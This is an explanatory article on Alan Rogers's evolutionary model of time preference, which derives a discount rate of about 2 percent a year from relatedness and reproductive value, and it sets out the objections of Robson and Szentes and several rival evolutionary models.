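# Rogers's evolutionary model of time preference and the 2 percent discount rate

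## Discount rates, interest rates and Darwinian fitness

Time preference is the tendency to value a benefit more the sooner it arrives. Most economic models of saving and investment contain a number for its strength, which economists either estimate from behaviour or assume. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to predict this number from biology. If natural selection shaped how people weigh the present against the future, then facts about human reproduction should determine their discount rate. He estimated this rate at about 2 percent a year. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit that reaches the child a generation later counts for half as much as the same benefit to the parent now. A generation is a little under thirty years, and halving over that period is a decline of roughly 2 percent a year. In a comment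 on his paper, also titled *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (2008), the economists Robson and Szentes accept his basic insight but deny that the 2 percent figure follows from it.

### Four rates

A discount factor is the fraction of a benefit's full value that remains when the benefit is delayed, and a discount rate is the yearly rate at which that fraction shrinks. At a constant rate d, the factor after t years is e^(−dt). At 2 percent a year, a benefit keeps about half its value over 35 years and about 14 percent over a century. The term "the discount rate" is used for several different quantities, and a claim that holds for one may not hold for another.

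- Pure time preference is the discounting of wellbeing only because it comes later. Someone who would accept a slightly worse headache next year to avoid one today, with no doubt about being alive to suffer it, has a positive rate of pure time preference.
- An individual's discount rate describes how a person trades goods now for goods later, whatever the reason. A person who is indifferent between one apple today and 1.65 apples in ten years discounts apples at 5 percent a year. Impatience may explain this, but so may the risk of dying first or the expectation of having plenty of apples by then. Measured rates are typically above 10 percent a year, according to Jason Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, a summary of this literature.
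- The real interest rate is the return on saving after inflation. It is a market price, and everyone who lends or borrows on the same terms faces the same one.
- The social discount rate is the rate for comparing present and future costs and benefits in public decisions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines the matching discount factor as a threshold: the most consumption that society should give up today in return for one extra unit at a given later date.

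Rogers's model predicts the preferences of individuals and, through them, the real interest rate. It contains no argument about what governments ought to do. The term "social discount rate" can mislead here, because in the biological literature it can refer to a prediction about behaviour. Sozou (2009), in *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population*, uses it for the rate at which natural selection would lead an organism to discount future benefits to its local community.

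The Ramsey formula, which economists use to set social discount rates, shows how pure time preference can differ from an interest rate:

i = δ + ηg

Here i is the interest rate, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast marginal utility (the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption) falls as people grow richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice as much to spend if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The product ηg is a reason to discount future goods even without impatience, because people will probably be richer later and need the goods less.

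The figures that Greaves collects show how much this matters. The French Lebègue report of 2005 set pure time preference at zero, growth at 2 percent and η at 2, which gives a social discount rate of 4 percent. In 2008 the economist William Nordhaus used the same growth and η but set pure time preference at 1 percent, which gives 5 percent. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1 percent for pure time preference, 1.3 percent for growth and an η of 1, which gives 1.4 percent. Avoiding a pound of damage a century from now is worth about 25 pence today at Stern's rate and less than one penny at Nordhaus's. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* applies the same formula to British public spending, where pure time preference is only one component of the first term.

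Read as advice, the formula implies that a small public project raises total wellbeing if its return exceeds δ + ηg. Greaves explains that the market interest rate equals that sum only if society already saves the right amount and private investors receive the whole return on what they invest. She considers the second condition wildly implausible, since so many investments help or harm people who have no part in them. A correct prediction of the interest rate therefore would not determine what the social discount rate should be.

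### Irving Fisher's diagram

To get from preferences to an interest rate, Rogers borrows a diagram that the economist Irving Fisher published in 1930. The horizontal axis measures a person's consumption now, and the vertical axis measures the same person's consumption at some later age. Each indifference curve joins combinations that the person finds equally good. The steepness of a curve at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of later consumption that would just make up for losing a small unit today. The curves are steep on the left, where the person has little now and would want a lot later in exchange for giving any up, and they flatten towards the right.

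A straight "market line" joins all the combinations a person can reach by lending or borrowing. Its steepness is e^(iτ), where i is the interest rate and τ is the delay in years. At 2 percent over 35 years, the steepness is about 2, so each unit lent today returns about two units.

Suppose a woman would give up one unit of consumption now for 1.5 units later. The market rate is 2 units later for each unit now, so she lends. As she lends more, her present consumption falls and her future consumption rises, so she requires a larger return for each further unit she gives up. She stops lending when she requires 2 units. A neighbour who initially requires 3 units later for each unit now borrows until he requires only 2. They began with different degrees of patience or different incomes, but at the margin both are now willing to trade present for future consumption at the market rate.

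The diagram also has a 45-degree line, along which consumption is the same at both dates. Nobody on that line expects to be richer later, so the ηg term in the Ramsey formula is zero, and any remaining preference for the present must have another source. Fisher's analysis does not specify the exact shape of the indifference curves, a gap Rogers hoped to fill.

### Fitness, relatedness and reproductive value

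Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use a small example to explain why natural selection would produce preferences rather than leave people to observe which choices lead to more children and act accordingly. Option A gives two offspring with probability two thirds and one otherwise. Option B gives two with probability one third and one otherwise. An individual who tries each option once, picks whichever did better and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on B a third of the time. An individual born with a preference for A always chooses A, and so has 5/3 expected offspring, compared with 14/9 for the experimenter. People have too few children to learn much from their own results, but an inherited preference reflects the results of many ancestors.

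In the simplest models, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it is expected to have, given its genes. If carriers of one gene variant leave 1 percent more offspring in each generation than carriers of the alternative, that variant will double in number relative to the alternative in about 70 generations. Where generations overlap, as they do in humans, biologists measure fitness by the long-run growth rate of an individual's descendants, which depends on the timing of births as well as their number.

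Relatedness, or Wright's coefficient r, is the expected share of genes that two individuals have in common by descent. A mother passes on one of her two copies of each gene, so her daughter has an even chance of inheriting any rare variant the mother carries, and r is one half. It is one quarter for a grandmother and her grandchild, and one for an individual and herself.

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 how a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives at their own expense. According to Hamilton's rule, it spreads when

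r × b > c

where c is the helper's loss in expected offspring and b is the relative's gain. Take a woman who gives up one expected child so that her full sister, to whom she is related by one half, can raise three more. The gain of three counts as one and a half, which exceeds the loss of one, so a gene that disposes women to such help will increase. If the sister could raise only two more, gain and loss would cancel exactly and the gene would neither spread nor decline. Rogers stretches the word "altruism" to cover cases in which helper and recipient are the same person at different ages. Saving for one's own old age is then help to a recipient with a relatedness of one, and a single calculation can cover both personal saving and gifts to children.

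Help often changes someone's chance of survival rather than the number of her births, and an added chance of survival means more future births for some people than for others. Reproductive value, a concept from the geneticist R. A. Fisher (no relation of Irving), makes the conversion. For a person of age x it is

v(x) = the sum, over all ages y from x onwards, of [l(y)/l(x)] × m(y) × e^(−ρ(y−x))

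The ratio l(y)/l(x) is the chance that a woman of age x lives to age y, m(y) is the number of births she can expect at age y, and ρ is the population's growth rate. In a population of constant size, a woman of 20 who can expect four more children has eight times the reproductive value of a woman of 40 who can expect half a child. At 50 the value is usually zero. A benefit to a woman of that age cannot increase the number of children she has, though it may still raise her fitness if she uses it to help her daughter. Rogers and his critics later disagreed about exactly how reproductive value should enter a person's preferences.

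The last factor in the formula discounts later births at the rate of population growth. A baby born into a population of two million makes up half as large a share of the gene pool as one born into a population of one million, so early births count for more in a growing population. R. A. Fisher drew a parallel with finance in a passage that Collins quotes in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (2013). He compared a birth to the loan of a life, which the child repays by having children, and the population's growth rate to the interest rate at which the repayments match the loan. He also noticed that populations, even in thinly settled countries, seemed to grow more slowly than money did at interest.

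### Evolutionary equilibrium

Rogers connects the biology to the economics by hypothesizing that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed them would spread. Suppose that two units of consumption later have the same effect on fitness as one unit now, but people insist on three units later before they will give up one now. They will turn down an offer of 2.5, although accepting it would raise their fitness, so a mutation that made its carriers accept would spread. If people instead settled for 1.5 units, they would accept trades that lowered their fitness, and a mutation that made its carriers more demanding would spread. Preferences stop changing only when people ask for exactly two units. People are then indifferent between choices that leave their fitness the same, so their indifference curves coincide with lines of equal fitness.

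Irving Fisher argued that people lend and borrow until their own rate of substitution equals the market's. At equilibrium, the market interest rate therefore equals both the rate of exchange that leaves a person equally satisfied and the rate that leaves fitness unchanged. A biologist who can calculate the rate that leaves fitness unchanged can predict the interest rate.

Rogers assumes only that time preferences reached an evolutionary equilibrium at some time in the past and that people bring those preferences to modern credit markets, so his model does not require prehistoric people to have had banks. Robson and Robalino add that hunter-gatherers, who could hardly save or borrow, still had to choose between present and future whenever they passed resources from one generation to the next. The model's weak point is the equilibrium, which Rogers adopts as a hypothesis and supports only by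 the fact that its predictions look roughly right, not by independent evidence.

An obvious objection is that people learn patience from their parents and neighbours, so genes have little to do with it. One common reply is that natural selection also shaped the human capacity for learning, so people tend to learn whatever selection would have favoured anyway. Rogers thinks that both go too far. He had tested them in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) on an imaginary species in a changing environment. Some members find out for themselves which behaviour suits current conditions, which is accurate but takes effort. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which is easier but may give them outdated information. Copying is an advantage while it is rare but not once nearly everyone copies, so selection leads to a mixture of the two.

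He then asked how closely behaviour in this species would match the predictions of a model that left out culture. He found that the correlation between the two equals the efficiency of individual learning divided by the efficiency of copying. In the case he plots, individual learning delivers a tenth of its potential benefit and copying a fifth, so the correlation is one half and the model explains a quarter of the variation in behaviour. The model explains nearly all the variation when the two ways of learning are about equally efficient, and almost none when copying is far more efficient. Rogers expected such models to predict the choice of which foods to gather well, because supplies change too fast for tradition to keep up, and to predict hunting techniques poorly, because they are hard to discover alone.

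Based on this work, he wrote in 1994 that ignoring culture might make his model of time preference only slightly less accurate. He may be right, but the earlier paper gives no reason to think that patience resembles foraging more than hunting technique. The paper also assumes that the payoff from a behaviour does not depend on how many others adopt it, which is untrue of saving, because the return on saving varies with how much other people save.

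### Hansson and Stuart's identical generations

Rogers credits the method of setting the fitness trade-off equal to the trade-off in people's preferences to *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990). In their model, population size depends on available resources, and natural selection continues until the environment supports as many people as it can. The people who remain behave as if they were adding up the wellbeing per head of present and future generations without discounting later generations. They follow the golden rule of saving, which is to save at the rate that gives the highest consumption that can be sustained across generations.

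Even so, they still discount goods, at the rate of population growth, because a larger generation has to share whatever its parents set aside. If the population grows at 1 percent a year, a store of grain must grow by about 35 percent over thirty years to feed each person as well as before. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used the growth of European populations since 1500 to estimate a rate between zero and a few percent a year.

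For most of human history, however, populations barely grew, so the same reasoning gives a rate close to zero. Rogers attributed this result to Hansson and Stuart's assumption that parents and offspring are genetically identical, which he considered unrealistic. Sozou likewise observes that models of this type treat every recipient as kin with a relatedness of one. In such a model, a parent loses nothing genetically when a benefit goes to a child instead, so population growth is the only reason to discount. Human children share only half of a parent's genes by descent, which gives parents a reason to discount even when the population is not growing.

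## How Rogers derives a rate of about 2 percent a year

To derive a rate from this reason for discounting, Rogers imagines a gene variant that makes a woman give up a little of her chance of surviving now to improve a relative's chance of surviving τ years later. The variant loses copies through the woman (the donor) and gains copies through the relative (the recipient). Rogers calculates how large the gain must be to balance the loss, then applies the result to a mother who saves for her daughter.

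### The neutrality condition

Let c be the reduction in the donor's chance of survival and b the increase in the recipient's. Multiplying each by that person's reproductive value converts it into births. A woman who can expect four more children loses 0.04 of a birth, on average, if her chance of survival falls by one percentage point.

Rogers makes two deductions from the recipient's gain. He multiplies it by relatedness, r, and by e^(−ρτ), the discount on later births in a population growing at rate ρ. The variant neither spreads nor declines if

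c × v_D = r × e^(−ρτ) × b × v_R

where v_D is the donor's reproductive value when she makes the sacrifice and v_R is the recipient's when the benefit arrives. This is Hamilton's rule with survival converted into births and a discount for population growth. Dividing through gives the marginal rate of substitution in fitness, which is the later gain in survival that makes up for each unit lost now:

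b/c = e^(ρτ) × (1/r) × (v_D/v_R)

In the earlier example, the population is constant in size, a woman of 20 can expect four more children, and a woman of 40 can expect half a child. If the older woman is the younger one's mother and can help her at once, b/c is 2 × 0.5/4, or one quarter. Selection would favour a mother who gave up one percentage point of her own survival for more than a quarter of a point for her daughter. If instead the woman of 20 is saving for herself at 40, r is one and b/c is 4/0.5, or eight, so she would need eight points of survival at 40 to make up for losing one point now.

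Because these differences are so large, the condition gives different discount rates for different transfers. Rogers obtains a single rate by choosing a case in which the two reproductive values are equal.

### From mother to daughter

In a same-age transfer, a mother gives up resources now and her daughter benefits when she reaches the mother's current age. For example, a woman of 30 with a daughter of 5 would be saving for the daughter's thirtieth birthday, 25 years away. The delay equals the mother's age when she gave birth, so it averages one generation, T, which Rogers defines as the average age of mothers at the birth of their daughters.

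Because mother and daughter benefit at the same age, their reproductive values cancel. With r equal to one half, the condition becomes

b/c = 2e^(ρT)

This is a rate of exchange between chances of survival, but people lend and borrow goods. Rogers therefore assumes that extra consumption improves survival, and does so by less the more a person already has. If the daughter will be as well off at 30 as her mother is at 30, an extra meal does as much for one as for the other, and the same ratio applies to consumption. At equilibrium it must equal the steepness of Irving Fisher's market line over one generation, e^(iT):

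2e^(ρT) = e^(iT)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln 2 + ρT = iT, and dividing by T gives

i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

For T, Rogers uses the 28.9 years recorded for Taiwan in 1906, and he sets ρ close to zero, its average over most of human history. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the interest rate is 0.693/28.9, or 2.4 percent a year. Rounding this to 2 percent matters over long periods. A benefit a century away keeps 14 percent of its value at 2 percent a year, but only 9 percent at 2.4 percent.

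The choice of population changes the result only slightly. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration*, an archaeological study, cites a cross-cultural survey by Fenner that puts the average age of mothers at 25.6 years among hunter-gatherers and 27.3 in industrialized nations. Those ages give rates of 2.7 and 2.5 percent.

### Where the halving comes from

The factor of two in this derivation comes from relatedness, not delay. A benefit to a woman's fraternal twin sister today also counts for half as much as the same benefit to herself, even though there is no delay. Time enters the formula only because a daughter takes a generation to reach her mother's present age. A granddaughter takes two generations and has a relatedness of one quarter, which gives a yearly rate of (ln 4)/2T, the same as (ln 2)/T. Each further generation halves the value again, so the rate stays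 constant.

For any other degree of relatedness r between parent and offspring, −ln r replaces ln 2. If offspring were genetic copies of their parents, as in Hansson and Stuart's model, r would be one and ln r would be zero, so only ρ would remain.

The term also disappears when a person saves for her own later life. She may still prefer to consume now, as the woman of 20 does in the example above, because her reproductive value will fall. Rogers includes this effect in the usefulness of consumption at each age, so in his model she applies no further discount for the delay itself. Economic models usually assume that the benefit of consumption does not depend on age, which Rogers finds impossible to reconcile with evolutionary equilibrium.

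In Rogers's model, population growth affects interest only by changing which preferences evolve, and evolution is slow. The relevant ρ is an average over a long stretch of prehistory, so he expects the real interest rate to stay near 2 percent whatever the current rate of population growth. He therefore rejects reading the formula to mean that interest rates rise when population growth speeds up, which would give a rate of 4.4 percent instead of 2.4 at 2 percent growth.

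### The assumptions

The derivation relies on seven assumptions. Rogers himself qualified some of them.

- Fertility at each age is fixed, so resources affect only survival. This allows reproductive value to do all the conversion into births. In a same-age transfer an effect on fertility would cancel anyway, since mother and daughter would gain equally from the same food at the same age, but it could change the predictions for other transfers.
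- Effects on survival are small and brief. Gains and losses are then proportional to the amounts that change hands. A large gift could make the daughter richer than her mother had been, and each further unit would do her less good.
- The donor knows who will benefit, and at what age. Rogers calls this a simplification and drops it in his second model. Robson and Szentes object that he never discusses the chance that the intended recipient dies first. That is true of the mother and daughter here, but his second model does allow for deaths.
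- The mother transfers a positive amount, which economists call an interior solution. If her best choice is to give nothing (a corner solution), her required return may be higher than the market's and the equation fails. Rogers concedes that a donor will not help every possible recipient, and Robson and Szentes later made this assumption a main target.
- Successive generations are equally wealthy. If daughters could expect to be richer than their mothers, the rate would be higher, much as growth raises it in the Ramsey formula.
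- The population barely grew during prehistory. This is a safe approximation, because growth of even 0.1 percent a year would multiply a population about 22,000 times in 10,000 years.
- People's own rates of substitution match the market's, as in Irving Fisher's diagram. Without this step, the result would be a prediction about preferences and not about interest rates.

Rogers supports the assumption of equal wealth with a Malthusian argument, which he credits to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose that clearing land for one's children returned three units of food a generation later for each unit invested now. That exceeds the two units that parents require, so they would invest more and raise larger families. As the population grew, good land would become scarce and the return would fall until it reached two. The population would then stop growing, and a daughter would consume as much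 at 25 as her mother did at the same age. The argument fits a farming society near the limit of its land much better than a modern economy, where incomes have risen for generations.

### When the recipient is uncertain

A woman of 20 who saves for a date twenty years away does not know who will need the savings. By then she may have several children or none, or she may be dead. In his second model, Rogers assumes that the benefit goes to the living person for whom it has the greatest genetic value, either the woman herself or one of her descendants.

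The value of each possible recipient, compared with a benefit to the donor now, is

r × e^(−ρτ) × v_R/v_D

Rogers ranks all possible recipients, down to the fifth generation of descendants, by this value. He uses birth and death rates to calculate the probability that each will be the highest-ranked one alive when the benefit arrives. The discount factor is the average of their values, weighted by these probabilities.

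In the earlier example, a benefit that reaches the woman at 40 keeps one eighth of its value if she uses it herself and half if it goes to a daughter who is then 20. Suppose she has an 80 percent chance of having such a daughter and otherwise uses the benefit herself. The discount factor is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.425.

To get realistic figures, Rogers needs data on births and deaths by age. Nobody has these data for prehistoric populations, so he uses records of populations in which couples do not limit births to reach a target family size. The number of births varies greatly among such populations, but the pattern by age is similar. His main calculation combines the births of Mormons in 19th-century Utah with a model life table, a standard schedule of death rates that demographers use when records are incomplete. The table implies a life expectancy of about 45 years. He then scales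 births so that the population neither grows nor shrinks.

For a woman of 20, the resulting discount rates are 5.9 percent a year between ages 20 and 25, 5.0 percent between 25 and 30, 1.2 percent between 30 and 35, and 0.7 percent between 35 and 40. The average over all twenty years is 3.2 percent, so a benefit that arrives when she is 40 keeps about 53 percent of its value. Most of the loss occurs in the first ten years:

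| Age when the benefit arrives | Average discount rate from age 20 | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.9% | 74% |
| 30 | 5.5% | 58% |
| 35 | 4.0% | 55% |
| 40 | 3.2% | 53% |

In her twenties, the woman herself is the likely recipient, and her reproductive value is falling. By her thirties, her children are increasingly likely to be the best recipients. Their reproductive value rises as they approach adulthood, because they have survived the dangerous early years and are closer to having children themselves, and this almost offsets the further decline in hers. Discount rates rise and fall in this way about once a generation, but by less each time as the possible recipients spread over more ages and generations. For benefits more than 50 years away, people of every age discount at about 2 percent a year, which agrees with the simpler formula.

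Rogers repeated the calculation with other data. With birth data for Taiwanese women, discounting peaks in the late twenties rather than at about age 20. Men's rates depend somewhat on how late in life they become fathers. The long-run rate stays near 2 percent in every case.

Mortality has little effect on the predicted discount rate. Rogers found that the rate hardly differed between a population in which women live 20 years on average and one in which they live 80. A high death rate makes a person less likely to survive to enjoy a later benefit. But a population with a high death rate can maintain its size only if the survivors have many children, so each person whom the benefit saves contributes more births, and the two effects nearly cancel. They don't cancel if higher fertility doesn't offset the danger, as when one woman alone faces an unusual risk of death or when a population is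 dying out.

The second model still describes survival rather than consumption. To derive an interest rate from it, Rogers has to assume that extra consumption improves the survival of the donor and every possible recipient equally. This is a strong assumption because the recipients may include both a toddler and a woman of 60.

### Do young adults discount fastest?

For delays of five to ten years, the model predicts that children not yet in their teens discount slowly, young adults very fast, and older adults at a rate in between. Rogers thought everyday experience supported this, since young adults often seem to live for the moment, and they commit the most crime. He also noted that studies of college students had found rapid discounting, while studies of people near retirement had not. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the two groups differ in income and other ways besides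 age.

In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) asked 596 people in the United States, aged 20 to 80, to choose between an imaginary sum now and a larger one after a delay of between one month and ten years. Older participants discounted less, as Rogers predicted, but the correlation with age was only 0.13, so age accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in discounting. Two earlier reviews of many such studies also found a small difference in this direction.

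Among participants aged 35 and over, discounting declined with age only in the lower- and middle-income groups. Wan and colleagues suggest that a lack of money causes stress, which makes people impatient, and that older people cope with stress better. Reproductive value plays no part in that explanation. The study therefore gives some support to Rogers's claim about the direction of the age effect but little to his claim about its cause, and the effect is much weaker than his curves suggest. His model also underestimates how impatient people are in general. Even the 5.9 percent it predicts for a woman in her early twenties is well below the rates of over 10 percent that Collins describes as typical.

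### Changing rates without changes of mind

A person reverses a preference by planning to wait for a larger reward and then taking a smaller one when it becomes available. Someone who decides on Monday to diet on Tuesday may eat cake when Tuesday comes. The economist Robert Strotz and the psychologist George Ainslie had shown that such reversals must occur unless people discount at a constant rate. The rates in Rogers's model are far from constant, yet he found that they produce no reversals.

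In Rogers's model, the discount rate depends on how old the person will be rather than on how far away a benefit is. Suppose a woman of 20 can choose between 100 units of food at 35 and 120 units at 40. She discounts the years between 35 and 40 at 0.7 percent a year, so she will wait for anything above about 104 units and chooses the 120. When she reaches 35, the rate for those years is still about 0.7 percent, and she still prefers to wait.

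Now suppose her rates depend only on delay, so she always applies 5.9 percent to the next five years and 0.7 percent to the period between fifteen and twenty years away. At 20 she again plans to wait for the 120 units. But at 35, the 100 units are available immediately and the 120 are five years away. She now requires about 134 units to wait, so she takes the 100.

Rogers showed that in the first case the relative value of two future benefits depends only on the discount rates between their two dates, not on when the person compares them. His calculated rates nearly fit this pattern, because the curves for people of different starting ages almost coincide. A study finding that people discount faster over short delays than over long ones therefore does not show that they will abandon their plans, unless it also shows that the pattern stays the same as they age. People do abandon diets and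 savings plans, and Rogers's model does not explain why.

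## Objections to the derivation and rival evolutionary models

Rogers derived his figure of about 2 percent from same-age transfers, in which a mother saves for the time when her daughter reaches the mother's present age. Robson and Szentes accept his general method, agreeing that a mother's utility should be the sum of her own reproductive value and that of the descendants her choice affects, and that a relatedness of one half influences how she trades the present for the future. But they show that mothers may have no reason to make same-age transfers, in which case relatedness does not determine the interest rate.

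### When the best transfer is zero

Robson and Szentes imagine a species whose members live for at most three periods. Everyone survives to age one, and after that the chance of surviving each period rises with consumption. At ages one, two and three, each individual pairs with another of the same age and the couple has two offspring. Individuals have income only at age two.

A mother aged two can save for a newborn daughter or a one-year-old daughter. The newborn will use the savings at age one, when she would otherwise have nothing, while the one-year-old will use them at age two, when she will have her own income. Only saving for the one-year-old is a same-age transfer, because that daughter will use the savings at the age her mother is now.

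Savings grow by an interest factor R each period, and the population grows by a factor g. Mother and daughter have the same resources at age two, so an extra unit would benefit them equally. The mother therefore only has to compare one unit for herself with the R units her daughter would get, divided by 2 for relatedness and by g for population growth. If R is less than 2g, the best same-age transfer is zero. For example, if the population is constant (g = 1) and R is 1.5, a unit saved for her daughter is worth only 0.75 units to the mother, so she keeps it for herself.

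Rogers's equation then becomes an inequality. It implies only that savings grow to less than twice their value over a generation, which is true at any interest rate below 2.4 percent a year.

Mothers in this example do save for their newborns, because even a little food greatly improves a one-year-old's chance of survival. The return they require depends on food's effect on survival at age one compared with age two. Relatedness still contributes a factor of two, but the other factors can make the required return much higher or lower.

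Rogers took from Hirshleifer the Malthusian argument that investment drives the return over a generation down to two, but that argument does not solve this problem. Robson and Szentes also let the return fall as total saving rises. In their example, saving for newborns is enough to keep the return below two, and the population settles at a constant size without any same-age transfers. They reach the same result in a longer version where individuals may help any living relative and save any amount, but cannot borrow.

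The example is artificial, but it shows that the 2 percent figure does not follow from natural selection and relatedness alone. It does not show that prehistoric parents made no same-age transfers. Robson and Szentes themselves cite evidence that most saving in the modern United States benefits descendants rather than the savers' own old age. They also note that adults in foraging societies give children a great deal of food, but this helps the children while they are young, so it is not a same-age transfer.

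### Mothers of different ages

Robson and Szentes point out that one market interest rate cannot satisfy mothers who give birth at different ages. A woman of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday needs her savings to double in 20 years, which takes an interest rate of (ln 2)/20, or 3.5 percent. A woman of 30 who saves for her newborn's thirtieth birthday needs her savings to double in 30 years, which takes a rate of (ln 2)/30, or 2.3 percent.

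At Rogers's rate of 2.4 percent, savings grow only 1.6-fold in 20 years, so a mother who gives birth at 20 saves nothing for her daughter. Savings slightly more than double in 30 years, so a mother who gives birth at 30 saves until her daughter can expect to be richer at 30 than the mother is now. Her saving conflicts with the assumption that successive generations are equally wealthy. Rogers avoids the problem by using the average age of mothers, but each mother's decision depends on her own age when she gave birth.

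### Children who receive different amounts

Robson and Szentes also object to Rogers's use of R. A. Fisher's formula for reproductive value, which treats all babies as equally valuable. But babies whose mothers save for them are more likely to survive, so their births should count for more.

In the three-period example, mothers aged two can provide for their newborns, but mothers aged three have no income and cannot. Suppose one-year-olds have an 80 percent chance of reaching age two if their parents saved for them and a 20 percent chance otherwise, and half of all two-year-olds reach age three. By Fisher's formula, a three-year-old has about 73 percent of the reproductive value of a two-year-old. Accounting for her children's lower chance of survival reduces this to less than half.

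A mother aged two who used Fisher's formula would therefore overvalue her own survival to age three relative to her daughter's survival to age two. She would keep too much for herself and save too little. A mutation that made its carriers save more would spread, so the preferences Rogers describes are not in evolutionary equilibrium.

### Does Rogers ignore mortality?

Robson and Szentes also criticize Rogers for ignoring the risk that the recipient dies before the benefit arrives, although they consider this a relatively minor problem. The criticism is correct for his same-age formula but not for his model with uncertain recipients, which allows for deaths.

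That model also partly resolves the objection about mothers of different ages, because it averages over recipients of many ages instead of relying on a single delay. The other two objections remain, because the model still uses Fisher's formula and predicts an interest rate only if people make the transfers it describes.

Mortality does not affect Robson and Szentes's main argument either. In their example, a competitive market divides the savings meant for daughters who die among the daughters who survive. If half the daughters die, each survivor receives twice as much, which offsets the risk of death, so the best transfer is still zero when R is below 2g. If those savings were lost instead, same-age transfers would be even less attractive.

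Rogers did not reply in the June 2008 issue of the *American Economic Review*, which published the comment. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) repeat the objections in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* and mention no reply.

### Population growth, mortality and shared disasters

Other evolutionary models explain discounting without relatedness. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that people should discount at the sum of the population growth rate and the death rate when each person's risks are independent of everyone else's. A woman who delays having a child for a year may die first, and if she survives, the child will join a larger population. If 2 percent of adults die each year and the population grows by 1 percent, she needs about 3 percent more expected births to make up for the delay. Relatedness makes no difference,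 because she is equally related to the child whichever year it is born.

If the death rate fell by one percentage point for everyone, population growth would rise by the same amount and the discount rate would not change. Rogers also found that mortality hardly affected his predicted rate, and for a similar reason.

Population growth averaged close to zero in prehistory. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly death rates ranged from 1 percent for ten-year-olds to 4 percent for sixty-year-olds. Mortality alone could therefore produce a discount rate of about 2 percent.

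The discount rate is higher when droughts, epidemics or other disasters kill many people at once. Suppose each adult has two offspring and then dies. If half the offspring survive in every generation, the population stays constant. If 90 percent survive in good times and 10 percent in bad times, average survival is still one half, but a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. Shared risks therefore reduce long-run growth.

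A disaster that kills the same share of every age group does not change the advantage of having children early rather than late. Selection therefore favours the discount rate that suits ordinary years, when the population is growing. Some modern hunter-gatherer populations grow by more than 2 percent a year. If prehistoric populations also grew at 2 percent between rare crashes, adding death rates of 1 to 4 percent to that growth rate would give discount rates of 3 to 6 percent, even though long-run growth was close to zero.

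### Discounting over the life course

Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, ask how an organism should divide its energy between growth, survival and reproduction. They predict that discount rates are high at birth, fall until about sexual maturity, and rise again later in life.

A young child who gets extra food grows larger and can then gather more food, which helps her grow even faster. Food is therefore worth much more to her now than later, but the difference shrinks as she approaches her adult size. The risk of dying in childhood does not affect her choice between food at five and food at eight, because she will have no children unless she survives both ages. For adults, the discount rate is the sum of the death rate, the population growth rate and the yearly increase in the energy needed to have a child. It rises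 later in life as deaths become more common and having a child takes more energy.

Parents reduce these differences by feeding their children. If these transfers involved no waste or risk, they would continue until everyone discounted at the rate of population growth, which was typically zero. Chu and colleagues expect waste and the deaths of parents to prevent this, leaving a flatter U-shape.

This is almost the opposite of Rogers's prediction that children discount slowly and young adults fastest. The evidence is mixed. Lu, Lu and Lu (*Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, 2022) found a U-shaped relationship between age and discounting among 242 Chinese participants. Wan and colleagues found a slight decline with age among American adults. That fits neither a peak in childhood followed by a long rise nor the large differences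 that Rogers predicted.

### Does sexual reproduction make people impatient?

Robson and colleagues challenge the idea that relatedness makes people impatient. In their 2012 model, adults divide their income between their own survival and their newborn children's survival, and nobody can save. They compare a species that reproduces sexually with one whose offspring are genetic copies of a single parent.

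In the sexual species, parents keep more for themselves, because each child has only an even chance of inheriting the gene that determines how much they give. This factor of one-half is the same for children born this year and next year, so it cancels when a parent compares income in the two years. The remaining effect is that parents who keep more are more likely to survive until next year, which makes them more patient. In Rogers's calculation the factor does not cancel, because a mother compares her own consumption with her daughter's.

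This result depends on how resources affect newborns. Sexual reproduction lowers the discount rate on income if each extra unit of resources improves a newborn's survival by the same amount, but it could raise or lower the rate if the benefit of each further unit declines. The model excludes same-age transfers, so it does not test Rogers's calculation directly, but it shows that sexual reproduction need not cause impatience.

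The same model predicts that younger adults discount faster than population growth and mortality would justify, and older adults more slowly. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until about age 45. If they also give more to each newborn as their production rises, an extra unit of food does less good each year, so they value extra income now more than extra income later. After 45 the pattern reverses.

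The main differences between the four models are as follows.

| Model | What causes discounting | Who discounts fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Relatedness, population growth and changes in reproductive value | Young adults |
| Robson and Samuelson | Population growth and mortality, with a higher rate when disasters are shared | No age group, if disasters affect all ages equally |
| Chu and colleagues | Returns to growth in childhood; mortality, population growth and the rising cost of births in adulthood | Young children and older adults |
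| Robson and colleagues | Population growth, mortality and changes in how much newborns benefit | Children and younger adults |

Researchers still disagree about relatedness. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) include a calculation in which each death removes a whole genome and each birth replaces slightly less than half of one. If 2 percent of a constant population dies each year and each birth counts for half, the genetic lineage shrinks by 1 percent a year, which gives a discount rate of about 1 percent, assuming no risk of human extinction. Doubling the death rate would double this figure, whereas it would make little difference in Rogers's model.

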